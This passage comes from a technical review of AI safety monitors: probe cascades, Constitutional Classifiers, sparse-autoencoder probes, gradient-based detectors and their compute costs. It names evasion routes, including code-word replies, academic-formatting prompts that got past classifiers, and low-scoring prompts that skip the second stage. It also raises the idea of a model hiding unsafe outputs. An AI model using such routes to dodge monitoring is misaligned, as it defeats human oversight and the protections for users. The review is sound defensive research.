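The team therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between.

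Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by their effect on the weighted error, whereas McKenzie and colleagues deferred the prompts with scores nearest the median. Their procedure starts with Flash judging every prompt, then reassigns prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, where the probe is most confident. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds the least error per call to Flash saved. Sometimes a step reduces the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

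The best cascade deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues estimated that it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Both figures can be right only if the deferred prompts were much shorter than average, since running Flash on 8% of prompts of typical length would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them. An appendix gives the deferred share as about 3%, which is closer but still too high to match the estimated cost if the prompts were of typical length.

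The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, and much less well established than the saving in computation. The confidence intervals are wide, and most overlap. The team found the best operating point by trying different thresholds on the test prompts, which tends to make the result look slightly too good. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one quantity.

According to Kramár and colleagues, this work informed the cyberattack probes that Google has since put into its public Gemini products. They do not report how often those probes flag real users.

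### Anthropic's first experiments

Anthropic first used separate language models as monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. Running extra language models on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could do some of the monitoring.

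They trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test included about 2,500 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier system. The main measure was a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and gives equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%.

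A probe that averaged all the tokens did worse than the smallest language model in the comparison, which used about 0.6% as much computation as the model it was protecting. The same probe did much better when it took the highest moving average of its token scores, the method that Google later tested on longer prompts. Its performance was then between that of language models that used 2% and 9% as much computation as the protected model. Another probe did about as well by adding a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the conversation was harmful, and reading the activations there.

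The team then used the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade. The cascade treated prompts with low scores as harmless and sent the rest to the largest language model to judge. This cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the largest model alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the probe screens out many prompts that the language model would have wrongly flagged.

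If an attacker can write a prompt that gets a low score from the probe, the prompt never reaches the larger model. The team had not tested the system against people trying to do this.

### A probe that reads every layer

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed this into a system for real traffic. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Gemini probes, it also checks the model's reply as the model writes it. The earlier output classifier judged replies without the prompt, and attackers got past it by having the model use code words. For example, a reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that gives the phrase a second meaning.

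The probe is linear, but it uses the activations from all the model's layers at once. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one unusual token has little effect.

Training a probe to judge unfinished replies is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to discuss making a weapon. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a 50% chance of harm.

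To avoid this, the team weighted each position's training loss in proportion to exp(score). If the opening of the harmful exchange scores −3 and the dangerous part scores 3, a position in the dangerous part gets about 400 times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In the harmless exchange, the same rule gives the most weight to any position with a high score. Training therefore strongly discourages false alarms, which is important because a single alarm is enough to stop a reply.

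Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe missed. The probe did nearly as well as a monitor that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and better than one about a third of that size. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

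Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku monitor worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of Haiku and the smaller language model, although the smaller model alone was not much worse than the probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with Haiku's than the smaller model's were, so the probe added more information. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which makes all the combinations look better than they otherwise would, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku.

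### How often it flags real traffic

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku monitor reads the exchange too, and the final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × Haiku score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and Haiku gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let the exchange continue. In Google's cascade, Flash's output replaces the probe's in uncertain cases, while a very high probe score is enough to flag a prompt. Anthropic's probe cannot block anything by itself, but it has slightly more than half of the weight in the final score after Haiku has scored the exchange.

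Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored conversations without affecting them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to Haiku, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Some of those 50 may have been harmful, so the false positive rate was at most 0.05%. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, one alarm in five would be real. That is far better than the figures for the Gemini monitors, but the comparison isn't fair, because many ordinary users ask about computer code and few ask about anything close to nerve agents.

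Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original Constitutional Classifiers' 0.38%, but their table also includes a version of the older two-classifier design that refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two newer systems without probes refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it cut computation about eightfold compared with the better of those two systems. The final system also had the lowest rate of serious failures in tests by hired attackers.

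### What the labs run in 2026

Anthropic still used this design in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards against cyberattacks in which a probe screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. The probe's verdict and a separate language model then together determine whether to block the conversation.

The probe's task here seems broader than in the earlier system, where it looked for harmful exchanges rather than a topic. This broader task is closer to that of OpenAI's systems, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe as starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology. A topic filter is easier to train, but it sends more harmless conversations to the second stage.

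On most interfaces, when the system flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A false alarm is now less disruptive to the user than an outright refusal, which makes it easier for Anthropic to accept more false alarms, and it has done so. When it launched Fable 5, the previous version, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

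That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges. A monitor that flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random would flag at least one exchange in about 5% of 100-exchange sessions. The Fable safeguards also cover more subjects, including security work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

The false alarms were common enough that Anthropic soon loosened the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 also lets users look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5, though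 still more than Claude Opus 5. Many of these changes concern what Anthropic wants to block, and even a perfectly accurate probe would block ordinary virology if its designers had labelled it as harmful.

The safeguards on Fable 5.1 caught nearly all of the harmful cyber requests in Anthropic's collection, so that test can no longer be used to tell whether a newer version of the safeguards is better or worse. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology as strong.

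A monitor also has to run on all the traffic it is meant to cover. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic for eleven months, until April of that year. The gap covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An error rate measured on monitored traffic does not account for such gaps.

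No AI company appears to have reported using a gradient-based monitor in production. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic cite GradSafe, a gradient-based method, as related work but did not include it in their comparison. Probes are easier to add to a running service. The model already computes activations as it writes each token, so a probe can stop a reply partway through. A gradient monitor would need a separate backward pass every time it updated its score.

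## Sparse features as monitors

The probes on Gemini and Claude give a score but no reason for it. Looking up which activations raised the score doesn't help much, because a single activation usually helps represent many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite activations as features that are easier for people to interpret. Several teams have tested whether a probe on these features makes a better monitor than one on the activations.

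### From activations to features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns one token's activations h into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training, which needs no labels, adjusts the weight tables W and the constants b to make the rebuilt activations ĥ as close to h as possible.

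Suppose h has two entries, the SAE has three features, K is 1 and the constants are zero. The encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for the three features. For h = (3, 5), the encoder computes 3, 5 and 5.8 and keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 5.8). The decoder returns ĥ = 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). If the third feature is active mainly on text about poisons, an operator can see what this token is about. But the SAE loses the difference between h and ĥ, which is (−0.48, 0.36), and a monitor that uses only z can't recover it.

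Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is most active, often with a language model's help. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the features they found related to deception and dangerous content. The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

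Sparse features could explain a monitor's alarm by showing which concepts triggered it, such as "poisons" and "request for instructions". A probe that needs only a few relevant features might also learn from fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in them.

### Four monitors on one model

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared four monitors on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

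| Monitor | What produces the score |
|---|---|
| Plain probe | A logistic regression on the last token's activations |
| Sparse-feature probe | A logistic regression on the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text |
| Asking the model | The difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" after a question about the text |
| Prompted probe | A logistic regression on the last token's activations after the same kind of question |

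The question might be whether the passage contains violence. Anthropic's early probe experiments also added a question to the prompt.

Two of the four tasks were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled. The third was to tell correct from incorrect answers among 10,000 that GPT-4o gave to difficult factual questions. The fourth was to tell positive from negative film reviews, with about 10,000 examples. The SAE had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active for each token during training. The sparse-feature probe used the 1,000 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

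The prompted probe generally had the highest AUROC when there were few labelled examples, but the sparse-feature probe was about as good when there were many. In a short summary of the work, Tillman and Mossing say that probes on sparse features beat plain probes in most of the tasks.

Asking the model worked well and needed no training examples, but all three kinds of probe could beat it when they had enough examples to train on. The gap was largest on the factual answers, where the activations revealed errors that the model's "Yes" or "No" often missed. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test of false denials, by contrast, asking the model worked about as well as a probe.

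The sparse-feature probe did worse than the plain probe on film reviews with few examples. Tillman and Mossing think GPT-4o gathers most of the information about a review's sentiment at the last token, so features from earlier tokens mainly add noise. Using the SAE only at the last token improved the results.

Sparse-feature probes also did less well on unfamiliar data. The team trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, then trained others on single messages and tested them on conversations. They did this for both harassment and violence, which gives four comparisons. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the sparse-feature probe was worse than the plain one on unfamiliar data in two of the four comparisons. The prompted probe was at least as good as the plain one in all four.

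Adding sparse features or the model's own "Yes" or "No" to a prompted probe barely improved it. With the largest training set, a probe on just ten features was competitive at detecting harassment, which was the most encouraging result for readable alarms.

Tillman and Mossing put little work into wording their questions and did not let the model reason before answering, so asking the model could work better than their results show. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on other data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

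They also warn that the question added for a prompted probe could act as a signal to a model that has learned to cover up its unsafe outputs. A probe that reads activations from the original conversation gives no such signal.

### How much of the gain comes from pooling

The comparison between plain and sparse-feature probes is flawed because the plain probe uses one token and the sparse-feature probe uses all of them. Some of the sparse-feature probe's advantage may come from using more of the text.

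Taking the highest value of each raw activation across the text doesn't solve this, and in Tillman and Mossing's tests it made the plain probe worse. If a "poisons" feature has the value 5.8 on one token and zero elsewhere, its maximum still means that the text mentions poison. A single raw activation has no such meaning, and the highest values come from different tokens, so the list of them may not describe any token. A plain probe with attention pooling would be a fairer comparison, but Tillman and Mossing did not test one.

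*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse-feature probes with plain probes under different pooling methods. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, sparse features won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the sparse-feature probe take the highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, and adding attention pooling to the plain probe's options then reduced it to 8.7%. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they are rough, but they suggest that pooling accounts for much of the apparent benefit of sparse features.

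### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. In most of the tests, they selected whichever of several kinds of probe did best on validation data, and measured whether adding sparse-feature probes to the options improved the final AUROC.

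With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected sparse features to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tested four such conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
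| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | Worse than plain logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test examples | Usually worse than plain logistic regression |

One task shows how a readable feature can fail. The probe had to recognise sentences containing "living room", and the SAE had a feature for that phrase. This feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when the team translated them into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. An operator who saw the label "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this drop.

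Anthropic had found the opposite in an early experiment on prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues translated their prompts into several languages and encodings. The classifier using sparse features had an AUROC of 0.96 on the translated and encoded prompts, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations. They had trained their SAE on extra biology text, which may have helped. Their raw-activation classifier also used the highest value of each activation, a method that works badly in the later studies. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better than the sparse features.

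### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse features on a task much closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

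The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single sparse feature could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

The plain probe made almost no mistakes on this test, so sparse features could not have beaten it by a useful margin. They did not match it either, and another experiment shows why. The team trained a plain probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activations that the SAE discards must therefore contain information that helps a probe detect new jailbreaks.

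After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as one of its tools and said others should still work on them.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In the discussion after the report, Sam Marks argued that such tests don't show whether SAEs work. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise any better than a plain probe. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that harmful intent is important to detect, so it still counts against SAEs if plain probes can detect it and sparse features can't.

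Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know what they want to find. A plain probe suits those tasks because it can use all the information in the activations. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, since it produces a list of candidates without needing labels. They cite a study that used sparse features to examine which chatbot replies people preferred, and found that raters in some of the data often favoured toxic ones. This kind of discovery can tell designers what to monitor, but it happens before deployment and doesn't require sparse features in the monitor itself.

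The best-documented use of sparse features is finding flaws in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. In their data, every harmful prompt was an instruction, so all the questions were harmless. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the plain probe's excellent result partly depended on using the SAE to find the flaw.

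Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They added formatting requests, such as one for a 150-word abstract, to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the altered prompts got past both the sparse-feature classifier and the plain one. Phrases the team found by studying raw activations were much less effective.

Plain probes can also reveal such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse features to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human-written ones more often ended in a space. They later found the same flaw by running a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. An SAE makes the search easier because it separates the clues a probe may rely on and often comes with labels for them. Designers can also remove a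 misleading feature from a sparse-feature probe without collecting new data. Marks considers this kind of correction more valuable than discovering unexpected problems.

### Explaining an alarm

A sparse-feature probe can explain an alarm by listing the features that contributed most to the score. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree on three features, one active on text about dangerous pathogens, one on text about making something airborne, and one on text about keeping a pathogen alive. Anyone can follow how the tree reaches a decision, but their decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

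The quality of an explanation depends on the features it uses. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one at a time for testing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.912 for plain activations and 0.838 for sparse features. Across the models Fomin examined, 28% to 44% of the most important sparse features were shortcuts that depended on particular collections. For example, email formatting marks a prompt as coming from a harmless collection of company emails.

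Fomin proposes a correction. A feature's contribution to the score is its value z times its weight w in the probe. He multiplies this by a retention score r, which is the smallest fraction of the weight that remains when he leaves out any one collection:

corrected contribution = z × w × r

Suppose a formatting feature has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 4.0. If its weight drops to 0.08 when one of the collections is left out, its retention r is 0.1 and its corrected contribution is 0.4. A feature for hidden instructions with a value of 3, a weight of 1 and a retention of 0.9 has its contribution corrected from 3.0 to 2.7, and it now ranks first.

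This changed the order of the top 20 features for about 98% of prompts, but it changes only the explanation, not the score. If the formatting caused the alarm, the corrected list hides the reason from someone investigating a false alarm, so operators would do better to see both lists.

Readable labels can also be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted part of the network to random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 in probing tests, against 0.90 and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. A feature can evidently look meaningful without corresponding to anything the model uses. In the paper's artificial test with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the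 variation in the data.

### Sparse features in use

At least one company has deployed sparse-feature probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system for detecting names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token from its sparse features. The training data were all synthetic, for privacy reasons.

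On real messages, the sparse-feature probe found more of the personal data than plain probes did, including those with attention pooling. This is the clearest practical success for sparse features, and it goes against most of the earlier results. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons: the shift from synthetic to real data may have been unusually large, much of the text was Japanese, and the SAE had only eight times as many features as the model had activations, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. In a separate test on English text alone, the sparse-feature probe did not beat the plain one.

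Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for its probe, compared with 51% for asking the same model directly. That gap shows that probing in general is useful, but not that sparse features are. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the sparse-feature probe and more partial ones. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that a company can add new ones cheaply once the system is running.

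The strongest recent result for harmful content comes from *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *NExT-Guard* uses an SAE to turn Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to judge whether a finished conversation is safe, into a monitor that scores each token as it appears. The method picks the 32 SAE features that best separate safe from unsafe examples and adds up their values, weighting each by how well it separates the two. The table compares the monitor's F1 scores with those of the original Qwen3Guard.

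| Test | Qwen3Guard 8B | NExT-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average of three sets | 84.4 | 90.8 |
| Replies, SafeRLHF | 63.2 | 88.8 |
| Replies, BeaverTails | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Replies, Aegis 2.0 | 85.1 | 82.9 |

NExT-Guard's higher average on replies comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where no other monitor in the comparison scored above 64. SafeRLHF may define harm differently from the other collections, and NExT-Guard could have learned that difference from its labelled examples, which came from public safety benchmarks. On the other two sets of replies, NExT-Guard did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard, although it has the advantage that it can stop a reply partway through. The main comparison did not include a plain probe on Qwen3Guard's activations, so the gains on prompts may not depend on sparse features either.

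## What each monitor costs to run

A monitor on a busy service runs millions of times a day, so even an accurate one can be impractical if it takes too much compute. The published figures are hard to compare because papers use different models and report seconds, operations or prices. Counting the arithmetic operations each monitor needs on the same model makes them comparable.

### Operations per token

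Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activations of width 4,096. Its forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token, because it uses almost every weight in one multiplication and one addition. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and needs 8,192 operations per token. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 270 million weights (4,096 × 65,536) and needs about 540 million operations per token.

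A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. The first passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the second combines the error signal with the activations to compute the gradient. A forward pass takes about 16 billion operations, so a forward and a backward pass together take about 48 billion.

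| Monitor | Operations per token | Compared with the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.002% |
| Probe of the Gemini design | 840,000 | 0.005% |
| Encoder with 65,536 features | 540 million | 3.4% |
| Separate language model of the same size | 16 billion | 1 times |
| GradSafe (forward and backward pass) | 48 billion | 3 times |
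| Gradient Cuff, at most | 1.8 trillion | 110 times |
| Influence test with 1,000 weight settings | 16 trillion | 1,000 times |

The first four rows apply when the operator already runs the model, so getting the activations takes no extra computation. GradSafe can't reuse that forward pass because it puts the prompt into its own template and adds the reply "Sure". But it processes only the prompt, while a probe may also have to follow a long answer. The Gradient Cuff figure is based on the assumption that the model reprocesses the prompt for each of the 110 queries.

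The count also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula McKenzie and colleagues use, this adds less than 7% for a text of 4,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long prompts in the Gemini test, it adds about 236 billion operations per token, 15 times as many as everything else. This doesn't change the amount of computation a probe adds, but a gradient monitor has to repeat all of these comparisons and then do a backward pass through them.

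The compute needed for sparse features depends on how many the monitor must calculate. An encoder with 512,000 features, as many as Tillman and Mossing used on GPT-4o, would add about a quarter to the compute of the forward pass at this width. A monitor that needs only 32 features, like NExT-Guard, could in principle compute just those in about 260,000 operations. That doesn't work if the encoder keeps only the largest values, because it must compute every feature to find them.

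Probes that first add a question to the conversation fall in the same range. If the software can reuse its work on the conversation, a 30-token question takes about 480 billion operations, or 3% of the forward pass for a 1,000-token conversation. A Mahalanobis distance on one token's activations takes about 34 million operations, and the monitor may need to compute it only once per prompt.

### A million times cheaper, or ten thousand

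McKenzie and colleagues report that their probe is about a million times cheaper to run than a language model used as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that theirs is more than 10,000 times cheaper. Both figures can be right because the two papers compare different probes with different monitors and measure cost differently.

A language-model monitor with 8 billion weights needs 16 billion operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues count 16,384 for their attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B, so the language model needs about 980,000 times as many. They seem to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations for the language model but as one for the probe. Counting both the same way halves the ratio to about 490,000. The size of the language model affects the ratio more. By their count, the ratio is about 120,000 for a model with 1 billion weights and 8.5 million for one with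 70 billion.

Kramár and colleagues measure a language model's cost by the price of calling it. Their probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, before ten heads score the result. At a width of 4,096, that takes about 840,000 operations, a hundred times as many as a linear probe. A language model with 8 billion weights would take about 19,000 times as many operations as their probe, which fits the reported figure of "more than 10,000". Google does not publish Gemini's size, so the match may be a coincidence. The team also treated the language model's hidden reasoning as free, which understates the saving.

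The difference between the two ratios has little practical importance, because even the larger probe takes only 0.005% as much compute as the forward pass. The assumption that getting the activations takes no extra compute matters far more. Goodfire's system for Rakuten ran messages through Llama 3.1 8B to read its features, so it needed a whole forward pass. A probe used that way takes about as much compute as a language model the size of the one it reads.

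### Memory, software and delay

During an ordinary forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In Llama 3.1 8B, the inputs to all the weight tables come to about 850,000 numbers per token, or 1.7 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing them takes 1.7 gigabytes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and would take about 1.5 terabytes for one of 900,000. The software can save memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass, but this adds roughly the computation of another forward pass.

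The gradient has one number for each model weight, so storing it takes another 16 gigabytes. Xie and colleagues ran GradSafe on four RTX 3090 cards with 24 gigabytes each. The 7-billion-weight model would fit on one card, but not together with its full gradient.

GradSafe also has to store a reference gradient. Keeping only the selected rows and columns reduces its size from about 13 gigabytes to about 2, if the selected slices are of typical length. The selection also improves accuracy. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

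Gradient monitors are also harder to run when a company processes many users' requests in batches. An ordinary backward pass adds up the gradients across the batch, but the monitor needs a separate gradient for each request. Software for serving language models is also usually built only for forward passes, and it may store the weights in a compressed form that backpropagation can't easily use. The operator might have to keep a second copy of the model on separate processors just for the monitor.

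A monitor's delay matters as well as its total computation. A probe on the prompt has its score almost as soon as the model has read the prompt, before the first token of the answer. Kramár and colleagues describe how an attention probe can also follow the answer without recomputing over the whole text for each new token. The probe keeps two running totals, one of the attention weights and one of the weighted scores. Each new token adds one term to each total, and the probe's score is the second total divided by the first.

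A gradient monitor has to finish its separate calculation before it can block anything. The operator can either make the user wait or let the model start writing, withholding the text until the monitor has finished.

### Measured times

The table gives published timings, which come from different processors and different prompts.

| Monitor | Model | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Vicuna 7B | 4.59 s |
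| GradSafe | Llama-3 8B | 3.2 s |
| Activation detectors | Gemma 2 2B | about 0.1 s |
| Influence test | Gemma 2 2B | 12 s |
| Influence test | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 s |

*SelfGrader* reports a much longer time for GradSafe than expected from its operation count. The two passes over a 500-token prompt need about 24 trillion operations, and a processor such as the H100 can perform several hundred trillion a second, so they should take about a tenth of a second or less. Much of the remaining time may be spent comparing some 200,000 slices of the gradient, a step that better software could speed up.

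Gradient Cuff takes less time than its query count suggests. On Llama-2 7B, Hu and colleagues measured 0.42 seconds for one query without the monitor. The full 110 queries took only 11.2 times as long, because the software ran them in batches. Most of the time needed to write a token is spent reading the model's weights from memory, and the processor can read them once for all the queries in a batch. If the first ten replies were enough to reject a prompt, the check took 0.97 seconds, or 2.3 times as long as a normal query.

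A busy service would probably not get this saving, because it already fills its batches with requests from different users and 110 extra queries would displace other work. The timings also seem to cover only very short replies. The A800 processor that Hu and colleagues used reads memory at about 2 terabytes a second, and it must read the whole model, about 14 gigabytes, to generate each token. A reply can therefore reach at most about 60 tokens in 0.42 seconds. That may be enough to find a refusal phrase, but a normal answer is often much longer.

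Gradient Cuff raised memory use on Vicuna from 26.1 to 42.4 gigabytes. SmoothLLM needed about as much time and memory but caught far fewer jailbreaks. A filter for improbable text caught 40% of jailbreaks, almost as many as SmoothLLM, and added only 0.03 seconds. For an operator with little computing power to spare, the filter is clearly a better choice than SmoothLLM, and Gradient Cuff is worth its four extra seconds only if it catches enough jailbreaks that the filter misses.

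Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed the influence test on a single H100. Testing 939 samples took about 3 hours and 10 minutes on Gemma and 6 hours and 45 minutes on Llama. The table's figures of 12 and 26 seconds per sample are these times divided by 939. No sample gets a score until the whole run finishes, because the test can compute its correlations only after measuring every sample at all 1,000 weight settings.

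The 939 samples probably include the 313 trusted examples, since the test sets contained 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts. If so, each new input took 18 seconds on Gemma and 39 on Llama. Larger batches would spread the time spent on the trusted examples over more inputs, bringing these figures closer to 12 and 26 seconds.

Smaller batches would give faster answers but use far more compute per request. At each setting, the test also takes a gradient step on eight trusted examples, which takes about as much compute as 24 forward passes. A batch of ten requests would need 10 + 313 + 24 = 347 passes per setting, or about 35 per request, compared with 1.5 in the published runs. An operator could instead save the 1,000 weight settings and the trusted losses, but 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-weight model take up 16 terabytes.

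Using fewer settings would reduce the running time. On an image classifier with one kind of backdoor, performance was unstable with fewer than 100 settings and levelled off at about 250. Cutting the number from 2,000 to 250 reduced the time per image from 120 to about 15 milliseconds. That is faster than TeCo, an earlier backdoor detector that took 64 milliseconds, but slower than STRIP, which took 3. If 250 settings were also enough for language models, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test, the times would fall to about 3 and 6.5 seconds.

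### Making gradients cheaper

A monitor that uses only the last layer's gradient needs no backward pass, because both factors of a token's gradient, the error d and the activations h, are available after the forward pass. Comparing two such gradients is also easy, because each is an outer product and their dot product is (d · d′) × (h · h′). Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its last-layer gradient has about 525 million entries, but the monitor needs to store only the roughly 132,000 numbers in d and h. However, GradNorm showed that a last-layer gradient may add nothing to a score built from activations and outputs.

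Running the backward pass through a few layers takes more compute but gives the monitor gradients that aren't directly available from the output and last activations. On the 8-billion-weight model, a backward pass through the last 15% of the weights, roughly the share that Sharma and colleagues used, would take about 5 billion operations, compared with 32 billion for all the weights.

Random projection compresses a gradient into far fewer numbers while roughly preserving dot products. It saves storage, but it saves no time if the software computes the full gradient first, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

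Projecting the two factors separately avoids building the full table. If P and Q are small projection tables, then

P (d hᵀ) Qᵀ = (P d)(Q h)ᵀ

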